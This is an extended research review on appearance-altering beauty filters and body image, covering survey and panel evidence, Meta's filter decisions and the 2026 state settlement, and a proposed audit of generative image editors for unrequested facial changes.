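Most evidence about filters in daily life will come from people who chose to use them, at least until researchers switch filters off in some schools and not in others. Surveys reach far more of these people than experiments do, and can follow them for months. But it is hard to tell from surveys whether filters changed their users or whether the users already differed from other people.

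### Scrolling and comparing

Some meta-analyses combine surveys to test whether people who use social media more feel worse about their bodies. Vlasak, Barth and Augner (2025) pooled 18 such studies in *Don’t feel comfortable in your own skin?* Mingoia, Hutchinson and colleagues (2017), in *The Relationship between Social Networking Site Use and the Internalization*, pooled six studies of whether girls and women who use these sites more have internalised the thin ideal more strongly.

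Other meta-analyses examine comparison instead of use. *The association between social comparison in social media, body image concerns* (Bonfanti, Melchiori and colleagues, 2025) covered 83 studies of how much people compare themselves with others online. *Social Comparison and Its Association With Disordered Eating Symptoms* (2026) covered 305 studies of comparison, online or not.

| Meta-analysis | People | What was correlated | *r* | Rough equivalent in *d* |
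|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vlasak and colleagues | 24,384 | Social media use and body dissatisfaction | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Mingoia and colleagues | 1,829 | Social media use and the thin ideal | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| Bonfanti and colleagues | 55,440 | Online comparison and body image concerns | 0.45 | 1.02 |
| Bonfanti and colleagues | 55,440 | Online comparison and eating disorder symptoms | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| *Social Comparison* (2026) | 126,702 | Comparison and disordered eating | 0.41 | 0.89 |

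The correlations with comparison are two to three times as large as those with use. They are also much larger than the *d* of about 0.3 that experiments with idealised images usually find. The surveys measure something different, so this gap does not mean that the experiments miss two-thirds of the harm. Experimenters decide which pictures a woman sees, while surveys on comparison ask how often she compares herself with other people. A woman who already dislikes her looks has more reason to make such comparisons.

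A single underlying worry, such as concern about one's looks, could produce the whole correlation. If that concern correlates at 0.67 with answers to both a comparison questionnaire and a dissatisfaction questionnaire, the two sets of answers will correlate with each other at 0.67 × 0.67 = 0.45, even if comparing oneself with others does no harm. The same person also usually fills in both questionnaires in one sitting, so a bad day or a habit of ticking extreme answers affects both. In the 2026 meta-analysis, results varied about 17 times as much as chance alone would produce, and were larger with certain questionnaires, including one that asks about comparing bodies, eating and exercise.

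Surveys might also give larger numbers because they pick up the effect of years of pictures. But Vlasak's small correlation fits Ferguson and colleagues' reply that people who see more media are only slightly more dissatisfied. Time online is a crude measure of exposure, since an hour of messages counts the same as an hour of selfies. In four of Mingoia's studies, researchers also asked about appearance-related activities, such as viewing friends' photos. The correlation with the thin ideal was on average 0.11 higher for these activities than for overall use, which is a reason to measure filter use directly. Mingoia's studies appeared between 2010 and 2015, five of the six came from Australia, and most covered only Facebook.

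### Which comes first

*Selfie-Evaluation* (2023), a meta-analysis of selfie habits, found that people who take and post more selfies tend to like their looks more, while people who edit more selfies tend to like their looks less. These correlations do not establish cause. In the Toronto experiment, posting an untouched selfie made women feel less attractive, so the simplest explanation for the first correlation is that people who like their looks post more often. Likewise, the second correlation may arise because people who dislike their looks edit more often, not because editing causes the dislike.

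Researchers use panel studies, which question the same people more than once, to try to tell whether filter use raises appearance anxiety or anxiety raises filter use. Ma, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Appearance anxiety and appearance-management behaviors on Chinese social media*, surveyed 339 women aged 18 to 35 twice, six months apart. They measured appearance anxiety, the fear that others will judge one's looks badly, and how far each woman agreed with statements about relying on beauty filters. Their cross-lagged panel model predicts each later score from both earlier scores. If filters raise anxiety, then when two women start out equally anxious, the one who relies on filters more should be more anxious six months later.

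She was, and the size of the difference follows almost entirely from three correlations. Early filter use correlated with later anxiety at 0.57 and with early anxiety at 0.46, and early anxiety correlated with later anxiety at 0.47. The effect of filter use with early anxiety held constant is then

$$\frac{0.57 - 0.46 \times 0.47}{1 - 0.46^2} = 0.45$$

Ma and colleagues found that women whose filter use was one standard deviation higher were, on average, 0.45 standard deviations more anxious at the second survey. Anxiety also predicted later filter use, with a coefficient of 0.28, so the path from filters to anxiety was, if anything, the stronger one.

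Those same correlations give a reason for doubt. Earlier scores on a questionnaire should normally predict later scores on it better than anything else does, but early anxiety predicted later anxiety less well than filter use, fear of negative evaluation, searching for beauty content or seeking likes did. Perhaps the first anxiety score captured a woman's usual anxiety only loosely. Controlling for it would then leave much of her usual anxiety unaccounted for, and the remainder would appear in the model as an effect of filter use. Searching for beauty content and seeking likes also predicted later anxiety, with coefficients of 0.38 and 0.50, so the result is not specific to filters. Average anxiety in the sample fell over the six months, so the model describes differences in anxiety between women rather than a steady worsening of the group caused by filters.

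Ma and colleagues acknowledge that two surveys cannot separate a change within a person from a lasting difference between people. Feng, He and colleagues (2026) could do so in *Editing selfies, eroding satisfaction* because they surveyed 1,160 Chinese women three times over a year. Their random-intercept model splits each woman's score into her long-run average and her departure from it. They used it to test whether a woman who edits more than she usually does is later less satisfied with her body than usual. A woman's temperament cannot explain such a link, because it is part of her average.

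Increases in editing predicted lower satisfaction six months later in both intervals between surveys, with coefficients from -0.25 to -0.45. Feng and colleagues describe a reinforcing cycle, but lower satisfaction predicted more editing only between the second and third surveys. The coefficients look larger than they are because they are measured in standard deviations of a woman's departures from her own average. If half of the variation in satisfaction came from stable differences between women, a coefficient of -0.45 would amount to about -0.32 standard deviations of satisfaction across all the women.

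This is the best survey evidence that editing harms the person who does it, and it is far stronger than the result for social media use in general. *Social media, body image, and the question of causation* reports a link over time of only -0.08 between use and body image across ten samples. Still, a change during the year, such as a break-up or weight gain, could both lead a woman to edit more and lower her later satisfaction.

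Panel evidence on teenagers is more limited. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *The longitudinal and reciprocal relationships between selfie activities and self-objectification*, surveyed 767 Chinese boys and girls twice, six months apart. Editing selfies and viewing them generally predicted growing concern about appearance, while posting them did not. The viewing result matters more for aggregate harm because it suggests that people can be harmed just by looking. Jarman, Marques and colleagues (2021), in *Prospective and indirect relationships between social media use and body satisfaction*, surveyed 1,911 pupils aged 11 to 16 three times in a year. Heavier use predicted more comparison and stronger internalisation of the thin ideal, which in turn predicted lower satisfaction. But their model fitted better with overall frequency of social media use than with photo-based use, which one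 would not expect if pictures caused the harm.

*A scoping literature review of the associations between highly visual social media* calls the evidence on photo editing mixed. It cites research in which people who edited photos without posting them worried less about their weight and shape soon afterward and felt less sad later. *Bodies on Display*, a 2026 review of research on girls and young women, found only four longitudinal studies and reported that researchers had measured more than fifteen different concepts as body image.

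Ma and colleagues also looked at media literacy, defined here as a woman's awareness that the pictures she sees are edited. Women with higher media literacy used filters less, but their fear of being judged predicted later filter use more strongly than it did among other women. Ma and colleagues suggest that knowing how much everyone edits may make an unedited face feel riskier, as it would in a positional race. The stronger link could be due to chance, because the test that found it was one of three exploratory tests and the only one to reach significance.

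### Studies of people's own filtered faces

*When the AI Self Becomes the Ideal Self* is a review of research on AI-altered images of the self that found only eight qualifying studies. The review describes its evidence as mostly cross-sectional, meaning that researchers questioned people once, but it lists only two studies as purely cross-sectional. Three others mixed several methods, one was an interview study, one combined three experiments with a survey, and one was the randomised slimming-filter experiment by Schroeder and Behm-Morawitz. The surveys still support much of the review's argument that filters widen the gap between the actual and the ideal self.

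In Garg and colleagues' surveys of Indian filter users, heavier use was associated with a worse body image at the time of the survey (a coefficient of 0.65), more fear of others' judgement (0.39) and lower appearance self-esteem (0.25). Their statistical model assumed that filter use affects these outcomes. A model with the direction reversed could fit data from a single survey just as well, so this design can do little to establish which causes which.

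In one study in the review, filters that enhance looks were associated with body dissatisfaction, while "goofy" ones were not. If the link came only from heavy phone use, it should have appeared for both. In another study, of 536 filter users, those who used filters to present an ideal self accepted themselves less, while those who used them to show their true self or transform themselves playfully accepted themselves more. Unhappy people may prefer beautifying filters, and the second study cannot show that any group would be better off without filters because it included only people who used them.

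### What Instagram asked teenage girls

In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported on internal Facebook research that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had copied and leaked. One slide read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." According to another, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse.

Facebook replied that its researchers had asked this question only of girls who had already said they struggled with body image. If 40% of girls struggle with body image, then 32% of that group is about 13% of all girls. The other two-thirds of the girls who answered said that Instagram made no difference or made things better.

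Facebook also pointed out in its defence that the survey covered twelve problems, including loneliness and sadness, and that more girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt for all of them except body image. That pattern also makes the body image result harder to dismiss. Girls who blamed Instagram out of habit, or because they had read that it was bad for them, would presumably have blamed it for loneliness too.

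To answer the question as worded, each girl still has to work out a cause for herself. She knows how she felt after scrolling, but not how she would have felt that evening without Instagram, which deactivation trials such as Project Mercury try to measure. She could overstate Instagram's effect if she blames the app for a mood she was already in. She could understate it if Instagram has raised the standard of appearance at her whole school, because she would have no reason to connect that to the app. The question also covered all of Instagram, so the 32% reflects models, diets and classmates' holiday photos as well as filters.

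### Filtered selfies in the surgeon's office

"Snapchat dysmorphia" is a popular term, not a diagnosis, for wanting surgery to look like one's filtered selfies. *Is "Snapchat Dysmorphia" a Real Issue?* (Ramphul and Mejias, 2018) traces the concern to newspaper reports in early 2018 in which several surgeons described requests that sounded like a filtered picture. One had a patient who brought such a picture. A year later, the American Academy of Facial Plastic and Reconstructive Surgery was using the term itself, and it reported in a statement that 57% of facial plastic surgeons said patients sought procedures to look better in selfies and on social media (AAFPRS, 2019).

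The more recent *Influence of Social Media Filters on Plastic Surgery* (Veras, Román Ledesma and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 68 surgeons. Of these, 62% said that patients often mention filters, 10% said they always do, and none said rarely or never. But only surgeons who had already treated patients whose requests filters had influenced could take part, which excluded anyone who could have answered "never". The survey also required five years of independent experience, yet 54% of respondents had practised for five years or less. Most respondents reported more repeat operations among filter-influenced patients, but none of those who tracked satisfaction found these patients less satisfied than others.

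Even a perfectly representative sample of surgeons would have a selection problem, because surgeons see only the people who consult them. Suppose that 80% of the 100,000 young adults in a city use filters, and that 1% of users and 1% of non-users consult a surgeon in a given year. Of the 1,000 young adults who consult surgeons, 800 will be filter users, even though filters caused none of the consultations. A patient who once would have brought a magazine cutting may now bring a selfie. Veras and colleagues cite studies in which up to 15% of people seeking plastic surgery met the criteria for body dysmorphic disorder, and a person with that condition might well turn to both filters and surgeons.

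Taritsa, Foppiani and Escobar (2025), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Image Enhancing Filters on Patient Expectations*, analyzed 426 responses to an online survey. People who had used AI enhancement expected more from plastic surgery than people who had not. They also expected fewer complications and less scarring. Filters give no reason to expect either, so these users may simply be more optimistic about technology or surgery. In a second survey, some people saw an enhanced "before" photo and others an unenhanced one, followed by the real "after" photo. Surgery seemed to achieve less to those who saw the enhanced photo, but if enhancement had no effect, a difference at least that large would still occur by chance about 15% of the time.

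*Researchers have decoded TikTok’s viral Bold Glamour filter* (Petrova, 2025) describes a study in which John Toms and colleagues photographed ten women and compared one unfiltered and one filtered picture of each. Software mapped nearly a thousand points on every face. The filter made the upper lip 25% taller on average and the lower lip 16% taller, narrowed the tip and base of the nose, and widened the jaw. Most structural changes were under 10%, and the most striking change was smoother skin. These effects resemble those of common cosmetic treatments, and slimmer noses and smoother skin are also among the requests Veras's surgeons hear most. But the study involved no patients, and Toms and colleagues did not ask the women how they felt or whether they wanted surgery.

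Recent procedure totals do not clearly show that filters are driving large numbers of young people to surgeons. AAFPRS (2026) projected a 19% rise in facial procedures in the United States and reported that patients now want subtle, natural-looking results. The American Society of Plastic Surgeons' *Lift Procedures Led Growth as Demand for Restoration Drove Plastic Surgery* reports that procedures fell by 9% in 2025 among patients aged 18 to 25. Growth was fastest, at 24%, among those aged 66 and over, the group least likely to have grown up with filters. Cost and fashion also affect these numbers, and procedures among the young might have fallen further without filters.

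## What companies, courts and regulators have done

In 2019, before researchers had published most of the experiments and surveys on appearance filters, Facebook (now Meta) temporarily banned filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. Its executives argued over whether to make the ban permanent. According to California Insider's *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial*, the ban covered effects that make-up could not replicate. US states settled on a similar limit seven years later.

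### How Meta decided

Meta consulted outside experts, who warned against the filters. *Are Instagram beauty filters harming teen girls?* (Hinchliffe, 2026) puts the number of experts at 18, and the states that later sued Meta put it at 21. The Washington State Attorney General's Office, summarising the states' complaint, says the experts told Meta that the filters could severely affect "both the individuals using the effects and those viewing the images", and that they considered children and people with a history of eating disorders or mental illness especially vulnerable. So Meta had heard about the possible harm to viewers, which an ordinary trial on individual users cannot detect.

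According to the complaint, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, cancelled a meeting on the subject and then vetoed a ban, calling the concerns "paternalistic". He explained his reasoning in February 2026, testifying in a Los Angeles lawsuit over social media addiction. Feiner (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg and his Ray-Ban entourage have their day in court*, reports that he wanted "quite clear evidence" of harm before restricting what people could express, and did not find the research compelling. He settled on a compromise in which outside creators could make most of the filters, except those that drew a surgeon's marker lines on the face, but Instagram would not make or recommend such filters itself.

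The vice-president of product design, whose daughter had body dysmorphia, told Zuckerberg by email that she disagreed and warned that "hard data to prove causal harm" would not exist for many years. She was right about the timing, as Schroeder and Behm-Morawitz did not publish their slimming-filter experiment until 2024, and the best panel study of selfie editing dates from 2026. Nobody has yet published a trial that compares whole groups with and without filters, so the evidence might still fall short of Zuckerberg's standard.

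His doubts had some basis. The experts had given their judgement without measuring the effect, and Niu later found that a beauty filter improved students' view of their own looks. But Meta was better placed than anyone else to collect the missing evidence, and a company in that position can delay action indefinitely by demanding clear evidence without collecting it. Meta had already switched the filters off, so it could have restored them in some countries before others and compared how teenagers felt.

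The compromise at least addressed the share of people who filter, which the loss depends on in the worked example. A platform can lower that share without refusing anyone if it stops recommending a filter. It is unclear how far the share fell. Zuckerberg testified that the filters had never been hugely popular. If so, a ban would have taken little away from users, but the harm from seeing other people's filtered faces would also have been small.

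### What the courts have decided

The states sued Meta in 2023. Meta relied partly on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law that broadly protects web services from liability for what their users post. In 2024 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed claims over infinite scroll, autoplay, like counts and the algorithms that choose what young users see. She held that Section 230 did not require dismissing the claims over appearance-altering filters, according to MediaPost's *Meta Must Face Consumer Protection Claims By State Attorneys General*.

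According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the states could base their claims of unfair practices on only three kinds of feature: filters, features that made it harder to limit time on the platform, and Instagram's option to hold several accounts. The states could therefore challenge filters more easily than the ranking that determines how many edited faces a girl sees.

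No court has ruled that filters cause harm. The plaintiff in the Los Angeles case, a 20-year-old woman, said filters had contributed to her body dysmorphia, and the jury ordered Meta to pay $4.2 million and YouTube $1.8 million. But Good Morning America describes her case as based on various addictive features, including automatic scrolling, so the verdict cannot be read as a finding about filters. Meta said it would appeal.

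In further testimony in August, a former Meta executive who oversaw responsible innovation told a Tennessee jury that Zuckerberg had shut out her concerns about surgery filters and teenagers, according to Law360's *Zuckerberg Waved Off Filter Criticism, Tenn. Jury Hears*. She also said that the company's employees generally meant well on safety. Such testimony and emails are good evidence of what executives knew and how they weighed it, but poor evidence of the filters' effects, because the executives were relying on the same limited research as everyone else.

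### The settlement between Meta and the states

The states' own trial began on 18 August 2026, and Meta settled eight days later. Every state except Florida, New Mexico and Texas joined the settlement, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group (EFF, 2026). Meta denied the allegations. It agreed to pay up to about $17 billion over ten years, limit teenagers to two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, and block their access overnight. *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) identifies two of the changes as measures against social comparison. Meta will hide like counts from teenagers and stop them from using what the agreement calls a "Cosmetic Procedure Filter".

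The agreement uses this term for a digital filter or augmented-reality effect that reshapes or "idealizes" a face so much that the result would otherwise require cosmetic surgery or extreme make-up. It exempts effects that turn the user into an animal or fictional character or distort the face for parody. It also exempts smoothing and make-up effects that do not alter the face's apparent structure or meaningfully change skin tone. The rule covers users whose stated or predicted age is 13 to 17 and starts on 27 February 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Settling States Face Deadline to Define Meta's Teen Cosmetic-Filter Rules* (2026).

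The states promised to send Meta a letter by 27 October with examples of acceptable and unacceptable filters. Neither the states nor Meta appears to have published the letter as of early December. Two days before the deadline, NPR quoted David Greene, a lawyer at EFF, asking what would happen if one state accepted a filter that lifts the eyebrows and another did not.

The agreement has a separate category, "Sensitive Aggregate Content", for material that is a concern only in quantity. Meta was working on the same idea before it settled. ABC7's *Teen safety updates coming to Facebook, Instagram, Messenger* reports that the company was testing ways to keep teenagers from seeing too many posts about nutrition, weightlifting or coping with anxiety, though any one of these posts might be helpful. The category is the closest the settlement comes to treating harm as an aggregate, but it concerns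 how much one viewer sees, not how many people post.

Lightly edited selfies would suit similar treatment, since a single one does no noticeable harm and several hundred a week might. However, while a platform can recognise a post about dieting from its words, its software may be unable to detect a smoothed cheek, especially if the user edited the picture in another app. The settlement instead classifies filters individually and allows or blocks each one.

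### Testing the line

Applied to edits that a fifteen-year-old might make, the definition gives clear answers in some cases and not in others:

| Edit to a selfie | Under the settlement's definition |
|---|---|
| Elf ears or a puppy's nose | Allowed as a fantasy effect |
| A gigantic chin, for a joke | Allowed as parody |
| Smoother skin in the same tone | Allowed as smoothing |
| A much smaller nose | Barred |
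| Shading that makes the nose look slightly narrower | Unclear |
| A slimmer waist | Apparently not covered, because the definition concerns the face |
| A new background from a generative editor that also shrinks the nose | Unclear |

Shading is a hard case. Make-up artists use it every day, which suggests that a filter may too, but the exemption for make-up effects requires a filter to leave the apparent structure of the face unchanged, and shading is meant to change it.

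Whether a filter's effect resembles make-up or surgery can also depend on the user's face. The filter in the earlier example, which moves every nose halfway towards a width of 32 millimetres, narrows a 33-millimetre nose by half a millimetre and a 42-millimetre nose by five. Make-up could probably imitate the smaller change, while the larger one might take surgery. Whoever classifies the filter has to choose a face to test it on, and it would look harmless on a narrow-nosed model.

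Generative editors fit the definition of a "digital filter" badly. The term might include them, but the states agreed to supply examples only of augmented-reality effects. An editor with no fixed rule for noses might leave one user's nose alone and shrink the next user's, so it cannot go on a list of permitted or forbidden effects. Kelly Frasier, who co-wrote a study of social media and teenagers' body image, told NPR that filters would probably be obsolete within a few years and that lawmakers should focus on AI more broadly.

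The exemption for smoothing is a serious gap if many teenagers, like Mia Lerner, find subtle edits the hardest to dismiss. The hiring experiment does not show whether they do, because it did not measure participants' views of their own looks. Kleemans's study does not either, because it combined retouching with reshaping.

Leaving body filters out of the ban is harder to defend, because the evidence of harm is stronger for bodies than for faces. Fashion may also be moving away from what the ban covers. Florencia Solari, who develops augmented-reality effects, told NPR that "Instagram face" was beginning to look clownish and that the trend was now towards extreme thinness.

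The rule also restricts only the use of filters, so teenagers will still see pictures that adults have filtered. As NPR points out, nothing stops anyone from editing a picture in another app and posting it on Instagram. In the worked example, a girl who filters gets 1 − 3*s* and one who does not gets −3*s*. When 80% of people filter, a girl who filters is at −1.4. If the rule stops only her, she falls to −2.4. She comes out ahead only if the rule also reduces the share who filter to below about 47%. The numbers are invented, so the exact threshold means nothing, but for any filter that gives its user an advantage, a ban that many of her friends evade can leave a girl who obeys it worse off than no ban.

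The financial terms do little to prevent such evasion. Meta will pay about $5.3 billion of the total only if TikTok and YouTube adopt similar time limits, overnight blocks and age checks. According to Calvert, those conditions do not include a filter rule, so the states gave Meta's rivals a reason to match the time limits but not the filter ban.

### The states' case and the objections

*Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, lists the filter ban among bans and blocks on "features known to be harmful". That description is too strong given the evidence. The states have a better argument, which also applies to hockey helmets. A girl who would rather nobody used filters can't make that happen by giving them up herself, but a rule for all teenagers on the platform can, as long as most of them follow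 it.

A settlement may also have been the only practical way to get such a rule in the United States. Legal scholar Leah Plunkett told NPR (2026) that a legislature would find it difficult, if not impossible, to require restrictions like the filter ban, because courts could treat some of them as limits on Meta's speech. *A view from DC*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that a court blocked a Virginia law that would have limited social media use to one hour a day. The settlement's restrictions do not face the same objection because Meta agreed to them.

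EFF regards this as a defect because, for ten years, Meta will have given up defences it could have raised against a law, and any participating state will be able to threaten it with enforcement. EFF worries most about the rules on content, which it fears state officials could use to keep teenagers from information about sexual health or abortion. Its narrower concern about filters is that the states will have a major role in deciding which effects a company may offer. The officials judging filters that narrow the nose, which may seem a trivial form of expression, would also be judging make-up, costume and parody.

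The privacy objection has force against the filter ban because a ban for teenagers works only if Meta knows who is a teenager. Under the agreement, Meta must apply some form of age check to every user in the participating states, including adults. After two weeks, it must treat new users who decline the check as teenagers, so an adult who declines for the sake of anonymity would also lose the filters. EFF also objects that the agreement limits how often the system may mistake a teenager for an adult, but not the reverse.

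After two years, Meta's age checks are still allowed to classify up to 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds as adults. That limit excludes those who deliberately get round the checks, and the teenagers who most want the filters have the most reason to do so. The filter rule also starts six months before Meta's deadline for putting the full system of age checks in place.

Turning off automatic beautification by default for all users would avoid this trade-off, because Meta would not need to know anyone's age. It would protect determined teenagers less, but it could still reduce the number of edited faces in a feed.

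Nobody yet knows whether the settlement will help. Jason Nagata, a paediatrician, told NPR's *Lights out, Instagram off?* (2026) that someone needs to evaluate the changes rigorously, and the psychologist Mitch Prinstein said that researchers still had to check that the changes were not making some children worse off. The settlement requires the changes only in participating states, so if Meta does not extend them nationwide, researchers could compare teenagers there with teenagers in Florida, New Mexico and Texas before and after February 2027. But only three states would be without the changes, and the change to filters is due to start at about the same time as several others. If teenagers in the other 47 states felt better, researchers could not tell whether the cause was the change to filters, the hidden like counts or an extra hour of sleep.

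### Other platforms and other countries

TikTok announced in November 2024, without a settlement, that it would restrict some appearance effects for users under 18, but not obvious jokes such as animal ears. Like the settlement, TikTok's rule depends on identifying minors and restricts who may apply an effect. Snapchat does not restrict filters for teenagers, according to NPR, and YouTube says it offers none.

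Some governments have required labels on edited images. An Israeli law in force since 2013 requires advertisers to disclose when they have edited a picture to make a model look thinner, and sets a minimum body mass index for models. Since 2017, France has required the label "photographie retouchée" (retouched photograph) on commercial pictures edited to slim or thicken a model's figure. In 2023 it extended the requirement to influencers, for whom it also covers changes to the face. Since 2022, Norway has required a standard label on advertisements, including influencers' paid posts, that alter the shape, size or skin of a body.

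These laws all concern commercial pictures. They would cover an influencer paid to advertise a face cream, but not a classmate's smoothed selfie, even though the classmate is a closer comparison for the viewer. They also work only if viewers discount a picture once they know it was edited, and experiments give little reason to expect a plain notice to have that effect.

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, recommend that platforms turn off by default any filters that can be associated with negative effects on body image, self-esteem or mental health. This recommendation doesn't depend on whether a surgeon could produce the same effect, and it could also cover smoothing and body-slimming. But platforms have to judge which filters qualify, using the same disputed evidence that Zuckerberg found uncompelling.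 The guidelines are not binding, although the Commission uses them when it assesses whether platforms comply with the law.

### What AI developers' rules say about many users

Rules for filters classify effects that someone designed in advance. The developers of general AI systems cannot list every output, so they publish principles for how their models should respond to requests. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to think and behave, says that because Claude usually cannot verify who is asking, it should imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the response that would be the best policy for all of them. Claude should refuse some requests even if only one sender in a million would use the answer to hurt others, but it can grant others even if most senders mean ill, because so little harm could result.

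If a thousand teenagers ask an image editor to smooth their skin and narrow their noses, a developer who uses the test only to look for bad intentions will pass every request, since none of the teenagers wants to hurt anyone. The test could also include what happens to the teenagers when they all receive the same answer. If they see one another's pictures, and the numbers are those of the worked example, each teenager gains 1 and loses 3 when every request is granted. The best response to one teenager then differs from the best policy for all of them, even though no one is misusing the editor.

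The constitution also gives a reason to worry about small, consistent errors. All copies of a model have the same weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so their choices are highly correlated and their mistakes compound. A human retoucher who likes narrow noses affects a few hundred clients, but an AI editor with the same slight bias alters all its users' photos in the same direction, which can make faces look more alike.

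OpenAI's Model Spec, the corresponding document for a company that does offer an image editor, gives great weight to what the user wants. This counts against unrequested beautification, such as giving a girl a smaller nose when she asked only for a beach background, but in favour of making her nose smaller if she asks. OpenAI's principles for users under 18, which it added to the document in December 2025, tell the model to be more careful with teenagers' body image and to avoid encouraging appearance ratings and comparisons. A chatbot that follows them should decline to score a fifteen-year-old's face out of ten. The principles give much less guidance on how an editor should treat her request for smoother skin, because any harm would depend on how many of her friends had made the same request.

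## Testing a generative feature before release

A developer can learn a good deal about aggregate harm before it releases a feature, even though it cannot judge that harm one request at a time. It can work out which kinds of aggregate harm are possible, measure how the feature changes faces, and run an experiment on people who use it and people who see the results.

Other researchers have proposed much of the general outline for such testing. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) divides evaluation into three layers: what a system can produce, how it affects the people who interact with it, and how it affects society. It notes that a harm can be hard to detect in individual interactions and still matter across a society. Few of the evaluations it surveyed went beyond the first layer, and three-quarters tested text. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative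 AI systems* (2025), Weidinger, Raji and colleagues recommend learning from aerospace and drug development and using measures that apply to performance in real use. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) calls for linking a model's behaviour to validated outcomes in people.

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, come closest to addressing the problem of filters. They argue that passing tests of individual outputs does not show that sustained use is safe. They also argue that the amount of evidence required should depend on the product, with less testing for a tool that does an isolated task than for a personal adviser. But their main example of accumulation is one person's history with a chatbot, whereas the effects of filters can also add up across people. The procedure below is therefore a proposal, not an established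 standard. Its general shape comes from these works and its details from the research on filters.

### Screening questions

Four questions, drawn from the ways in which filters could cause aggregate harm, help to decide which tests a feature needs:

| Question | Why a yes matters | What the developer should add |
|---|---|---|
| Do people who don't use the feature see its output? | An ordinary trial misses any loss that users and non-users share | A separate test on viewers |
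| Does its value depend on what other people have? | People may use it only to keep up | A survey about a world where everyone has it |
| Does one model serve everyone? | A slight bias moves every face in the same direction | A measure of how alike the faces become |
| Does the change happen by default? | One update can alter millions of faces, and users may not know | An audit using requests that don't mention looks |

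A private haircut preview that the app deletes afterwards gets a yes only to the question about a shared model. Skin smoothing that a phone's camera applies automatically probably gets four yeses.

The developer can answer three of the questions by looking at the product, but it has to ask people about relative value, and could use Bursztyn and colleagues' method to do so. If prospective users would pay for a feature that only they had, but would also pay for nobody to have it, they mainly want it to keep up with others.

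Almost any photo tool, even one that crops pictures, produces images that reach people who don't use it. This reach is a reason to audit a feature's output, which takes little work, but it doesn't mean the feature is harmful. A cropping tool would pass the audit immediately and need no further testing.

### Auditing what the feature does to faces

If someone asks a generative editor to add a dog to her portrait, any change to her face is one she did not ask for. A developer could test for such changes by running ten neutral requests like this one, based on what people commonly ask for, on a varied set of portraits. An eleventh request should be to return the photo unchanged. Because a generative editor redraws every pixel, even this request will shift the facial measurements slightly, and the developer can use that shift as the baseline for the other ten.

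The portraits should cover different groups evenly. Seo and colleagues used one portrait for each combination of seven racial groups, two sexes and six age bands. That balance is worth copying, but with only one person per combination, a single odd portrait can look like a group difference. Ten people for each combination of six skin-tone groups, two sexes and three age bands would make 360 portraits. Because the output varies from run to run, the developer could run all eleven requests twice on each portrait, which would produce 7,920 pictures. At the median of about five cents a picture that Ilyosbekov paid for commercial editors, generating them would cost about $420.

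The developer then compares each picture with its original:

| Measure | How to take it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the face | Mark the same points on both versions and divide distances by the gap between the eyes | Turning the head can look like slimming the face |
| Skin lightness | Compare the cheeks and forehead, then subtract any change in a wall or shirt | A new background brings new light |
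| Identity | Compare the two versions with face-recognition software | An editor that ignores the request scores highly |
| Attractiveness | Have people rate the faces, with no one seeing both versions of a face | Automated scores are a poor substitute |
| Unrequested changes | Count every feature that changed, for each kind of request | Automated labels contain errors |
| Range of faces | Compare how different people's faces are from one another, before and after | Blurring can also make faces look alike to software |

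An average change in shape can hide the most important effect. An editor that narrows wide noses and widens narrow ones might leave the average nose as it was while making everyone look more alike. To catch this, the developer can plot the change in each nose against its original width and fit a straight line. For the filter in the earlier example, which moves every nose halfway to 32 millimetres, the line is

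$$\text{change in width} = -0.5 \times (\text{original width} - 32)$$

The slope measures how strongly the editor pulls faces towards a template, and the template's width is the width at which the change is zero. An editor that took one millimetre off every nose would have a slope of zero, because it would shift the average without narrowing the range. Small errors in measuring the original photo produce a slightly negative slope even if nothing changed, so the developer should compare the slope with the one for photos it asked the editor to leave alone.

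To measure unrequested changes, Nair and colleagues built a table with a row for each change they requested and a column for each change that appeared. A large number in the "red hair" row and "stubble" column means that an editor often adds stubble when someone asks for red hair. They left out nose and jaw changes because these would have interfered with their measure of identity, and make-up because it is hard to identify. An audit for beautification would need columns for those features, skin texture and apparent age. The AI model that filled in their table agreed with human annotators about 80% of the time. If its mistakes before and after an edit were independent, at least one of the two labels would be wrong in about 36% of comparisons. The unchanged-photo request would show how many false alarms these mistakes cause.

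The range of faces is the hardest to measure well. *OpenFilter* relied on recognition software and also tested blurred and low-resolution versions of the pictures, which is a useful control because smoothing removes detail that distinguishes people. Human judgements may differ from the software's. Gulati and colleagues asked raters whether each face would stand out in a crowd. On this seven-point measure of unusualness, filtered women's faces scored 0.53 points higher than the originals, and filtered men's faces scored 0.09 higher. This does not rule out homogenisation, because a face can stand out among ordinary faces and still closely resemble other filtered ones. The developer could test for this by showing raters pairs of different people and asking how alike they look.

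Rating attractiveness takes the most work. Gulati and colleagues collected at least 25 ratings for each picture. At that minimum, testing one request on 360 faces in two versions takes 18,000 ratings, or 1,800 people rating ten pictures each. A developer could test only the two or three most common requests, but should not instead pick those where the automated scores changed most, because human ratings may not change in the same way.

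If the editor fails testing, the developer may be able to fix it without retraining the model. Seo and colleagues used software to describe seven aspects of each person's appearance, such as skin tone and nose shape, and put the description before the user's instruction. On a five-point scale, this reduced unrequested changes in apparent race by 1.48 points for Black people and 0.06 for White people, whose apparent race had changed little without the fix. They tested the fix on only one editor and did not measure attractiveness.

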